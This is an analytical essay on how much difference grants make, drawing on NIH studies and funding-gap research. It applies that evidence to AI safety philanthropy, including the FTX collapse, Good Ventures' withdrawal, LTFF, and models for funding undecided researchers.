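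The effect may be this small because extra money does little for researchers who are already productive, or because unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. A donor would conclude from the first explanation that the work a grant funds is worth little, and from the second that someone else would have funded it.

Jacob and Lefgren found some evidence for the second explanation. NIH eventually funded about a quarter of the applications that missed the cutoff, some out of order and others after revision. Winners also received about $22,000 less than losers over five years from the National Science Foundation, another government funder, though that is little more than 1% of an average grant. Jacob and Lefgren then read the acknowledgements in two papers by each of about 500 researchers, published three to five years after the application. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding.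 The losers' papers were less likely to list NIH, but no less likely to list at least one funder. Co-authors' grants, smaller funders and universities had apparently supported the work instead.

This check misses projects that were abandoned for lack of money, because they leave no paper to look up. It shows that the work unsuccessful applicants published had funding, but not that every rejected project found some. Jacob and Lefgren also didn't add up how much money these applicants raised, so they couldn't say what share of a lost grant other funders replaced.

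The method also provides little information about applicants far from the cutoff. An outstanding proposal might gain more from a grant than a borderline one, or might find another funder more easily. The results don't mean that NIH could close without much harm. One rejected applicant can turn to another funder, but if every NIH grant disappeared, all the recipients would compete for the same remaining money. Even now, a rejected applicant who finds a new funder may displace someone else.

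NIH's fellowships for new postdoctoral researchers had a larger relative effect. They added about 0.9 papers over five years to a base of 4.6, or roughly 20%. A fellowship is often a young researcher's only source of income, so a refusal is harder to make up for. At 2003 rates, a fellowship provided a stipend of at most $150,000 over three years, plus a payment to the host institution, yet it added about as many papers as a $1.7 million research grant. Paper counts don't measure quality, but the comparison gives donors a reason to look at what happens to people with no other means of support.

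### Where other funders are scarce

If American scientists publish almost as much without a grant because they find other money, grants should matter more where other money is scarcer. Norway is a good place to test this because one public body, the Research Council of Norway, is the main funder in every field. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) applied a similar cutoff method there. Unsuccessful applicants published about nine articles in the second to fourth years after applying, and a grant added five more, a 57% increase.

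If Norwegian researchers replaced none of the grant money they lost, and the two countries were otherwise alike, the difference between 57% and 7% would imply that American researchers replaced nearly nine-tenths of theirs. Neither assumption is quite true, since the grants, fields and decades differ, so the calculation shows only that replacement on that scale would be enough to explain the gap.

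Other results mostly fit the pattern. Adda and colleagues cite a study of emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union broke up, when other money was very scarce. The grants more than doubled publications and led some scientists to stay in research. But their review also cites a Dutch programme, open to all disciplines, whose grants had no detectable effect.

The American figure may also be low because Jacob and Lefgren counted only the lead researcher's papers. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) counted the papers of everyone a lab's grants had paid, including students and technicians. Each extra $100,000 from NIH was associated with about 0.8 more papers, of which only about 0.12 acknowledged the grant. At that rate, $1.7 million would be associated with about 14 more papers, about two of them acknowledging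 the grant.

The larger number is less certain, because Sattari and colleagues compared each lab's better-funded years with its worse-funded ones. NIH may fund labs that are about to do well anyway, and a student who wrote three papers in one lab might have written two of them in another. Still, a research grant mostly pays for the time of people other than the lab's director. In the same data, about three-quarters of each additional dollar of direct spending went to employees. A donor who judges a grant by the director's publications could therefore miss most of its effect.

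### Staff who leave while the money is late

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) tracked lab employees when their lab's funding was interrupted. They studied standard NIH grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and were renewed. In about a fifth of cases, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old grant ended, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more. Tham and colleagues used tax and census records to compare the staff of labs with these gaps to staff whose funding had continued without a break.

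The table shows how much an interruption changed the chance that someone was not working in the United States, averaged over the following five years.

| Staff | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labs with one major grant, all staff | +3.0 |
| – Postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 |
| – Technicians and other staff | +2.6 |
| – Faculty | +0.3 (no clear effect) |
| Labs with several major grants, all staff | −0.9 (no clear effect) |

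Tham and colleagues describe the 3 points as an increase of almost 40% relative to the 8-point rise among uninterrupted staff over the same period, as people finished their training and moved on. About half of the people pushed out of American employment by an interruption were missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Most of those pushed out also published less afterwards, including nearly all the postdocs and students. Among staff who kept working in the United States, those from interrupted labs later earned 20% less than the others.

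These results are compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's because the two teams followed different people. A senior scientist with a permanent post can wait for the next grant, borrow a colleague's equipment and still publish 14 papers in five years, but a postdoc whose salary stops in June can't go unpaid until September. As Jacob and Lefgren's results would suggest, Tham and colleagues found almost no effect on faculty. Many of Jacob and Lefgren's applicants also had several sources of money, and labs with more than one major grant lost nobody when funding was interrupted.

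A gift that covers a three-month gap can matter even if a foundation is certain to pay afterwards, because the foundation's grant won't necessarily bring back people who have left. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had started another job by the time the funding came through.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Much of the damage may therefore happen early, when staff hear that their salaries are uncertain and start looking for other work. If so, a donor should make an offer before the money runs out, and a firm promise to cover salaries, with the money returned if the usual funder pays, could do nearly as much good as the cash.

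The effect is also modest. In an AI safety group of ten people, 3 percentage points is 0.3 of a person. If the group spends $50,000 a month, covering three months costs $150,000, which is a lot to pay for such a small effect unless the donor gets most of the money back or the group is at unusual risk. The risk could well be higher in AI safety, where few groups have permanent posts and AI companies are ready to hire. It would certainly be higher for a group whose grant never came back, a case that Tham and colleagues left out.

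### Charities that stop raising money

A grant can also reduce a group's other income because the group stops asking for it. The simplest economic theory leaves this out. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) describes the theory as assuming that people care only about what they can buy for themselves and how much the charity can spend. The theory predicts that if the government takes $100 from them in tax and gives it to the charity, they will give $100 less. This prediction fails under more realistic assumptions, partly because people also care about giving for its own sake.

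The measured effect is close to the prediction, though mostly for a different reason. Andreoni and Payne used data on more than 8,000 charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* and found that private donations fell by about 72 cents for every dollar of government grants. A charity with a new $100,000 grant would end up only $28,000 better off. Reduced fundraising accounted for at least 70% of the fall. For some types of charity it accounted for more than the whole fall, which means that donations would have risen slightly if the charity had kept asking. Their earlier study, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, also found that arts and social service organisations cut their fundraising significantly when they received government grants.

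AI safety groups differ from these charities, and private gifts differ from government grants. A $5,000 donation is unlikely to change a group's fundraising plans, but a gift that covers half a year's budget might. MIRI dropped its 2024 fundraiser because it had enough money for two years.

This kind of displacement is less wasteful than it looks. When a director spends two months on research instead of fundraising appeals, the group gains research time that its accounts don't show, and the donors it didn't approach still have their money. It is uncertain whether those donors will spend it on anything as good. Small donors who give because a group asks them may not look for another AI safety project, whereas a foundation probably would.

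Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could reduce the loss by requiring charities to match part of each grant with new private donations. SFF's matching grants do something similar. A large donor can also ask the group how much it plans to raise from others with and without the gift.

### GiveWell's look-backs

Funders could measure displacement directly by finding out what happened to the projects they turned down. GiveWell has done this occasionally, but its formal reviews look at grants it made. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes how GiveWell staff return to a grant after two or three years and compare the results with what they had expected. Even these reviews are difficult, and GiveWell had to correct two of them after finding an error in its impact estimates within two weeks of publishing.

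A review of a past grant can establish what happened afterwards much more easily than what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell, for example, paid for advisers to help a government supply a pneumonia medicine. The share of health facilities stocking it rose from about 48% to 90%, and the government took over the cost. But the government had already been working towards this. The best evidence that the advisers helped was that stocks of the medicine grew faster than stocks of medicines the grant didn't cover. Funders of AI policy research will often face the same problem, since a law that follows a report may have been on its way before anyone wrote the report.

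GiveWell also reported, in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, that it had underestimated how many people would get mosquito nets without the campaigns it funded. Correcting this cut the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%. GiveWell had studied these campaigns for years and had far better data than any AI safety donor has, so an AI safety donor's guesses about what would happen without their money could easily be further off.

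According to the same review, GiveWell had also failed to check its disease figures against several sources. Once it did, it made about $34 million in grants that it probably wouldn't have made otherwise, and declined about $14 million that it would probably have approved. If GiveWell found out how many of the declined programmes got the money elsewhere, it could compare its estimates of displacement with a measured figure.

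### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has no records like NIH's, but the field has twice lost a large source of money for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of the work. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because, somewhat like a random draw, it separates the effect of money from the effect of merit.

The first was the end of the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried supported work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund opened in February 2022. Its staff resigned that November as the FTX exchange collapsed, and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some groups had hired people because of those promises. Others had received the money but couldn't safely spend it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover gifts it made before it failed.

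Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply for help. It also said that it would have to raise its funding bar because there was now less money for the same work. These two decisions make the collapse hard to use as an experiment. Suppose Open Philanthropy gave one of these groups $300,000 that would otherwise have gone to a newer project that never had an FTX grant. Anyone who followed only FTX's grantees would record a complete recovery, even though the field had still lost $300,000 of work.

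A fair test would therefore compare FTX's grantees with similar groups unaffected by the collapse, but there were hardly any. Every group that relied on the same few funders had to meet a higher standard to get a grant, and many were also hurt by the damage to effective altruism's reputation. Jacob and Lefgren could compare applicants who won NIH grants with those who didn't because one more refusal by NIH barely changes the supply of research money, whereas FTX's collapse changed the supply for everyone.

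FTX's collapse also affected the second shock. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures has written that when FTX arrived, AI safety and related causes seemed to be gaining a wider range of donors. After FTX failed, he was again preoccupied with the field's dependence on his money.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, the welfare of insects and wild animals, and some projects connected with the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. These areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It said the decision reflected its leaders' limited time and energy rather than the value of the work, and it hoped other donors would fund some of it.

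This looks like a better experiment than FTX, because most of the field kept its funding and could serve as a comparison. But Good Ventures didn't choose the areas at random. Moskovitz said in an online discussion that he felt less sure about them, and that they took the most attention and caused him the most stress and controversy. Other donors may avoid them for the same reasons. If so, replacement money would be scarcer here than for an ordinary AI safety group that lost a grant.

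A few months later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave away $19.86 million, compared with its estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The larger total does not by itself show that SFF was filling the gap that Good Ventures had left.

SFF did not give that or any other reason, and there are several alternatives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who advised SFF in 2021 and 2024, found far more good applications the second time (*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, 2024). Some of those may have come from groups that Good Ventures had dropped, but the field had also grown. About $0.85 million of the total was early money that SFF had sent to groups before its advisers settled on smaller amounts. SFF's giving then rose another 73% in 2025, to $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI (*SFF 2025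 funding by cause area*, 2025). A one-off rescue would not explain this second rise, though a growing fortune or growing concern about AI might.

The total also can't show that SFF replaced Good Ventures' money unless SFF funded the same groups that lost it. SFF's largest recommendations in 2024 totaled $2.8 million and were for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm. Part of the rest went to university labs working on fairness in AI. A donor has to look at particular groups to find out what happened after the withdrawal.

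**Lightcone Infrastructure** runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years. This included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong, so the withdrawal had begun before Good Ventures announced it. Lightcone's head has since said Lightcone can no longer get any money from Good Ventures. In 2024 SFF recommended $513,500 for Lightcone, about a third of what Open Philanthropy had been paying each year.

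Lightcone turned to the public for much of the rest. In its appeal for 2026, it said it would probably close and sell the venue if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that level, though some gifts may have come by other routes. By that count, anyone who gave more than $57,000 could believe their gift had kept Lightcone open. Lightcone had to campaign for the money, but it replaced enough to survive. It is still operating in December 2026 and has started Lightcone Commons.

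**Rethink Priorities**, a research organisation, secured support for its work on insects through 2026 from another foundation, the Navigation Fund. Its projects on wild animals and other invertebrates still had no secure funding some months after Good Ventures withdrew. It raised some money for its research on the possible experiences of AI systems but received no long-term commitments. In October 2025, Good Ventures said it was willing to fund such research again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. A donor who had supported either area in the meantime was therefore covering a gap of about 16 months, although nobody could have known that when Good Ventures left. The Navigation Fund's commitment ends this month, so the insect work may now need a new funder.

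**The Center for AI Policy**, which lobbied the US Congress for safety rules, shut down in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money to continue, even though SFF had recommended $288,000 for it in 2024. Its closure shows that support from one respected funder doesn't guarantee support from others. It is weaker evidence about the effect of Good Ventures' withdrawal, because a group like this might have struggled to find money anyway.

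### How little a few cases can show

If a donor traced four groups that had lost a major funder and found three still open, the usual 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 19% to 99%, which rules out almost nothing. A researcher would have to follow about 80 technical groups and 80 policy groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference if 80% of the technical groups and 60% of the policy groups replaced lost money, and few funders have dropped that many groups at once.

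The cases that are easy to find are unusual. Lightcone, for example, runs a popular website and could appeal to its readers. A team of two that lost its grant and took jobs at an AI company may have left only an out-of-date web page, so counting visible groups makes replacement look more common than it is. But a group that found a new funder within a month had no reason to write about it, which biases the count in the other direction.

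Survival is also a poor measure of what was lost. An organisation can stay open by dropping its riskiest project or choosing work that a new funder prefers, and an outsider would count it as rescued. Tham and colleagues could see this kind of damage only because tax records let them follow each employee for years, and nobody has done the same for AI safety researchers.

SFF and Coefficient Giving might be able to estimate roughly how often a refused group finds the money elsewhere. Both already know which applicants narrowly missed a grant, and SFF publishes a list of groups that would have received more from a larger budget. Two years after each decision, the funders could ask those groups, and others that narrowly succeeded, how much they raised in total, who left and which projects they gave up. One funding round would include too few groups, but several rounds from both funders might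 be enough.

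## Paying for a project or bringing in an undecided researcher

The NIH applicants whom economists followed had already decided what they wanted to study, but a donor to AI safety often meets people who are still undecided. For example, a grant could determine whether an engineer spends a year on safety research or takes a job at a bank.

Money for an individual can have three quite different effects. It can pay for work that will happen anyway. It can win over an *on-the-fence researcher*, meaning someone able to do a project who may or may not take it up. Or it can move a person from one useful job to another. The same formula gives the expected gain in every case:

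gain = (chance of doing the project with the grant − chance without it) × (value of the project − value of what the person would otherwise do)

The chance without the grant includes any chance that another funder would pay.

Suppose three researchers each propose a project worth 1 unit of good. Nadia has worked on hers at weekends for a year and will almost certainly continue. Omar is a physicist who also has an offer for a university post in a related field. Lena already does safety research at an AI company and would have to resign.

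| | Chance with the grant | Chance without it | Value of the alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, committed | 100% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Omar, undecided | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lena, already in useful work | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Omar's alternative is better than Nadia's, which counts against funding him. But a grant is five times as likely to change what he does as what she does, so funding him gains more than three times as much. The donor estimates that Omar has a 30% chance of doing the project unaided, and that chance would have to be above 66% for Nadia to be the better choice.

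The cost of each extra project shows the same thing. Suppose every grant is $100,000 and the donor pays only people who take up their projects. Out of 100 people like Omar, 80 would accept, at a total cost of $8 million, and 50 of their projects would not have happened otherwise, so each extra project costs $160,000. All 100 people like Nadia would accept, at a total cost of $10 million, but only ten of their projects would be extra, so each extra project costs $1 million.

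A grant would very probably move Lena, but her present job is nearly as useful as the project, so the field gains little. If her employer replaces her with someone who achieves 0.6 in the job and would otherwise have done nothing useful, the field loses only 0.3 when she leaves, and the gain rises to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the replacement comes from another safety group, that group then has a vacancy to fill. Overrating the project also does more harm with Lena than with Omar. If the project is worth only 0.8, funding her does slight harm (a gain of −0.08), while funding Omar still gains 0.15.

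### What money does for a committed researcher

The formula counts only whether a project happens. A grant can also make it happen sooner or on a larger scale, which adds

chance of doing the project with the grant × increase in the project's value

Nadia is certain to go ahead, so for her this is the whole increase. If Omar's grant covers only his living costs, Nadia becomes the better choice once the money makes her project 18% more valuable. It might do that by paying for an assistant, if she has time to supervise one, or for enough computing power to repeat her experiment on a larger model.

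Nadia might also spend less time asking for money. In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, which quickly funded Covid-19 research during the pandemic, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their working time on grant applications, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). If Nadia spends a quarter of her time this way and a grant halves it, her research time grows by a sixth. That alone would bring her almost level with Omar.

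About a third of recipients (32%) said their grant had sped up their work by a few months, which is roughly what the organisers had hoped for, and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. Only recipients answered, though, and people tend to be generous about a funder who has helped them and may do so again.

Their answers also cover only half of the formula. A scientist who couldn't do their Covid study would have done a different study, and the published figures don't show how valuable that other study would have been. This may be one reason so many recipients called their grant decisive even though scientists who narrowly miss an NIH grant publish almost as much as those who win one.

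Speed was unusually valuable during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a spit test for the virus, could not get timely money from its own School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of over $30 billion. The team had already decided to do the work, but a test that arrived a year later would have helped far fewer people. A policy researcher with a good analysis of a bill also needs money quickly if the vote is next month.

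Coefficient Giving is spending heavily on groups already committed to the field. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it describes how its staff encourage grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. The staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Both groups would very probably have carried on with much less, so the case for grants this large depends almost entirely on how much more they can do with the extra money.

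### How far grants change researchers' plans

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested whether the terms of a grant affect what researchers do with it. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 large American research institutions and analysed 4,175 replies. Each professor imagined receiving a grant to spend on any research. Myers and Tham randomly set its size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five changes the two most important ones the grant would let them make.

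The table converts their estimates into the effect of going from one extreme to the other, in percentage points.

| Change | Professors who chose it | Effect of $2 million instead of $100,000 | Effect of ten years instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge current projects | 61% | +8 | +3 |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +5 | +2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −7 | −9 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | −5 | +1 |
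| Be more accurate | 17% | −1 | +3 |

After Myers and Tham adjusted for the number of comparisons, only three effects were clear: both effects on speed, and the effect of a larger grant on current projects. Even these are small, given that the larger grant was twenty times the smaller one. The kinds of changes funders make, such as giving 15% to 30% more money or time, shift the answers by only a point or two.

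Longer grants made professors with tenure (a permanent post) more willing to take risks, but not professors without it, a difference the averages don't show. An undecided researcher without a secure job may therefore need more than a long grant to risk taking on an unusual project.

Myers and Tham also asked each professor to compare a grant of two to five years with one of six to ten years, and to name the sum at which the longer grant would be just as good. On average, the professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant, for an extra year. An extra year was worth about $71,000 to the fifth of the sample that Myers and Tham expected to care most about time, mostly younger and more cautious people who found it harder to raise money. It was worth $44,000 to the fifth they expected to care least.

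A funder that offers long, modest grants should therefore attract different people from one that offers short, large ones. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more by changing who applies than by changing what recipients do. They asked directly about recipients' plans, but inferred the effect on applications from stated preferences, without observing anyone apply. Nature (2024) pointed out that they also didn't examine whether different terms would make the pool of candidates more diverse. Only 3.3% of the people they emailed completed the survey, though those who did resembled the rest in their grants and publications.

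The result is a reason for donors to spend more effort finding the right people than refining grant conditions. It doesn't show that grants can win over the undecided, because everyone in the sample was already a research professor.

In an earlier paper, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers studied scientists' real decisions about what to work on. NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants of equal quality who had different chances of winning because of NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding, more than any common NIH grant provides, to change the content of their work by 30%.

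Scientists responded much more to how well a topic suited them than to the money on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that having past work among the closest 1% to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

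The $4 million figure is for established scientists with laboratories and years of specialised training. A 25-year-old programmer has far less to give up and should cost far less to redirect, though nobody has measured how much less. But the finding about closeness probably applies to AI safety too, so a donor who wants to bring in an undecided person should look for someone whose skills already nearly fit the project, such as a security engineer who could test AI models for weaknesses.

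### Career-transition grants in AI safety

Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays researchers just to change direction. AI safety has had such grants for years. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was among the main sources, and paid people to retrain or to try independent research. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. It closed in 2026 and no longer takes applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

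Small donors still have similar options. EA Funds has replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. Some of LTFF's managers plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

The most systematic public check on LTFF's grants is several years old. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants worth $803,650. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, and six had done worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Some of those people had produced work that was hard to find, so finding little online doesn't prove that a grant failed.

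Sempere noticed that grantees with experience in the work they proposed did much better. The video maker Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to explain AI alignment on YouTube. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But he was already making videos with about $12,000 a year from supporters, so some of the nine would probably have appeared without the grant. Donors face the same difficulty with many strong applicants, whose experience makes them likely both to succeed and to go ahead without the money.

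Open Philanthropy spent about $7.5 million on a similar programme from 2022 to mid-2025, according to Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. In *Career development and transition funding* (2022), Open Philanthropy warned that it was less likely to fund anyone who could get equivalent support elsewhere. This policy lowers the risk of replacing another funder's money, but it doesn't exclude people who would have lived on their savings and done the work anyway.

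Several people who received such grants say the grants made a big difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception, began safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant and later paused his PhD. He had worried about his finances and about giving up a stable career, but says that with the grant "there was no excuse anymore". He also says Apollo would not exist without MATS, the mentoring programme he joined next.

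Hobbhahn's account is one of the testimonials Bergal (2026) collects in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving to bring more people into the field, and says the testimonials are cherry-picked. Hobbhahn is a good example of someone who was undecided, but he had first read about the dangers of AI in 2015 and had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, so he might have entered the field another way a year or two later.

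Julian Hazell has both made and received these grants. As a Coefficient grantmaker, he argued in 2026 that grants had helped to start valuable projects and careers, and described some results as "genuinely exciting". His own career began with a Coefficient career grant and a fellowship, but he thinks he would probably have ended up in AI policy anyway, and that the two programmes mainly made him useful much sooner. If he is right, that head start can still be worth a great deal, but a donor who counted his entire career as the grant's result would overestimate its effect many times over. For example, a grant that adds two years to a career, bringing it to twenty, is responsible for only a tenth of it.

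In 2023 Coefficient's team also surveyed 329 people who worked on major global risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced them. Without a list to choose from, 60% named something the team had funded among their four main influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Only 4% named Open Philanthropy itself. This suggests that its money influenced people mostly by paying for programmes they then joined, and less often through personal grants.

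Bergal lists good reasons to discount these figures. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, respondents knew who was asking, and most of the effects dated from 2020 to 2022. An influence also isn't necessarily decisive, since someone can truthfully name a university group among their top four influences even if a book and two friends would have led them to the same job.

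*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for stronger evidence from 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. MATS was among the most open, but only 46% of its alumni answered its survey, and 30% said they would have joined without any stipend. The stipend can't have decided whether those people joined, though the mentoring might have.

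Thomas-Walters also asks something the programmes' surveys can't settle, which is whether a safety group that hires a graduate would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If so, the programme may have changed one person's career without adding to the field's work. This is most likely for junior posts, because the field has plenty of junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them.

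Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers quickly, not to be the only reason they get there. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents thought their published work would "possibly" or "probably" not exist without the programme. That combined figure is hard to interpret, since "possibly" could mean a 20% chance. Another reader suggested admitting some of the best applicants at random. Kidd objected that even slightly worse choices could do damage if only a few years remain before AI matches people at most work.

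Thomas-Walters's own proposal avoids this problem. Programmes already score their applicants, so they could compare what people just above and just below the cutoff were doing 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to learn much alone and would have to combine their records. Until they do, donors have plausible stories of career grants making a difference, but no reliable estimate of how often they do.

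### Project Tailwind and the search for founders

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders, in September 2026. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. If that is right, funders have money but too few founders to give it to, and a grant is useful only if it brings in a founder who wouldn't otherwise have come forward.

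Tailwind tries to make the decision easier for people who are hesitating. Its smallest grants run from $200,000 to $2 million and give founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea. They can apply for more as soon as the work is going well. Founders may pay themselves properly, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pay as "usually a solvable problem" if it is what holds someone back. Founders may also use the time to talk to existing groups and decide to join one instead. According to *About Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is employing talent scouts and offering a reward for successful referrals.

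The argument for making it easier to start something is that more people could then become founders. EA Funds makes the same case for its new fund, and says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. This is believable, because months of uncertain fundraising would deter people who have rent to pay and a secure job offer. But EA Funds was raising money when it said this, and gave no figures to support it. Tailwind is Coefficient's first such call, and Coefficient did not know at launch how much interest it would attract.

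Many of the people Coefficient Giving hopes to attract resemble Lena. It thinks many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. The gain depends on what they do now. Someone who leaves a company's safety team gives up useful work, and the company may or may not replace them with someone as good. Someone who makes models more capable may give up nothing of value by leaving, and a donor who thinks such work does harm would count its loss as a benefit. Pay is unlikely to sway employees whose shares have made them rich, though a grant could still pay the people they hire.

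Bergal goes further, arguing that many recent recruits to groups such as Redwood, Apollo and METR would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring in new people. Bergal reasons that anyone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own effect, but admits having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, agreed that people able to do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many were. If few are, the field could easily lose more than it gains when a donor draws people out of established groups.

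Another recent Coefficient grant is closer to Omar's case. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of them presumably would not do so otherwise. But much of their current work is also valuable, and Myers's results suggest that researchers whose work is already close to AI safety will be by far the easiest to attract.

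### Objections to favouring the undecided

If donors prefer undecided people, applicants have a reason to seem undecided. Nadia risks nothing by saying she is considering a job in finance. She would be much more believable if she said she would do the project anyway, because saying so could lose her the grant. Donors should give little weight to claims of indecision that no other evidence supports.

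The damage from being fooled is limited, though. Suppose half the applicants are like Nadia and half are like Omar, and all of them claim to be undecided. A donor who can't tell them apart gains 0.16 per grant on average. That is less than the 0.25 from funding only people like Omar, but more than twice the 0.07 from funding only people like Nadia.

A more serious worry is that people who hesitate at the start may give up later. Suppose Omar is a third less likely than Nadia to finish, so his project is worth 0.67 instead of 1. The gain from funding him then falls from 0.25 to about 0.08, barely more than the gain from funding her. The fading effect of NIH's targeted grants and the better record of LTFF's experienced grantees are both some evidence for this worry.

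But people hesitate for different reasons. Hobbhahn had wanted to do safety work for years but was worried about money, which a grant could fix. Someone who isn't sure that AI is dangerous, or who finds the research dull, will probably have the same doubts when the grant runs out. A donor should ask what is holding applicants back and mainly fund those whose obstacle money can remove.

Paying Omar can also seem unfair to Nadia, who works for nothing because she cares more. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected that groups that manage their money carefully get less help as a result. Such a policy could also do damage once people learned of it. If it led ten people like Nadia to abandon their projects, the loss of 7 units would cancel out the gain from 28 people like Omar.

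This is a good argument against a public rule that only undecided researchers can get grants. It is weaker against a single donor who makes a few private gifts, because hardly anyone will change their plans in response. A larger funder can pay committed and undecided researchers at the same rate, and use its time and recruiting to reach the undecided ones. It can also reward committed researchers after they produce good results, without requiring anyone to prove they are undecided.

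### Finding out who is undecided

Past behaviour is better evidence than a statement of intent, but every kind of evidence can mislead.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A written job offer with a deadline | The alternative is real | The applicant may never have meant to accept |
| A year of unpaid work on the subject | The project will probably go ahead anyway | Savings may be about to run out |
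| Well-paid jobs they have turned down | Pay matters less to them than the work | A new child or mortgage may have changed that |
| What they did after another funder refused them | How they act without a grant | The earlier project may have been cheaper |

A competing offer is particularly useful because the donor can check it. Neel Nanda, now a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street after university. Instead he did a year of AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic. A donor could have seen the offer, its deadline and the salary he would give up. Nanda gives much of the credit to an advice call and to meeting people who already did the work, so a donor should also check whether the applicant needs money at all, since an introduction might be enough.

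A donor can also ask the applicant what is the smallest grant for which they would take on the project. Myers and Tham used a similar question to measure how much professors valued time. Their respondents had nothing to gain from a false answer, but an applicant has a strong incentive to name a high figure. It also helps to ask for a plan at half the budget. If the applicant would still work full-time under that plan, the rest of the money would expand the project but isn't needed to get them to take part.

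People are probably more candid once nothing depends on their answer. MATS asked its alumni afterwards, and 30% of those who responded said they would have come without pay. A donor who makes several grants a year could have someone else ask recipients the same question after the last payment and keep their answers anonymous. The donor could also look up what refused applicants went on to do. Even ten or twenty cases would show whether the donor's guesses about undecided researchers are badly wrong.

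### Terms that make it easier to say yes

Timing matters most when funding an undecided person. If Omar has to answer the university by 1 March and the donor decides in May, only people like Nadia will still be waiting. A slow funder therefore ends up with committed applicants even if it would prefer undecided ones. EA Funds warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Large funders can move quickly. Coefficient approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A donor who can't finish checking in time can promise a few months' salary first and decide on the rest later.

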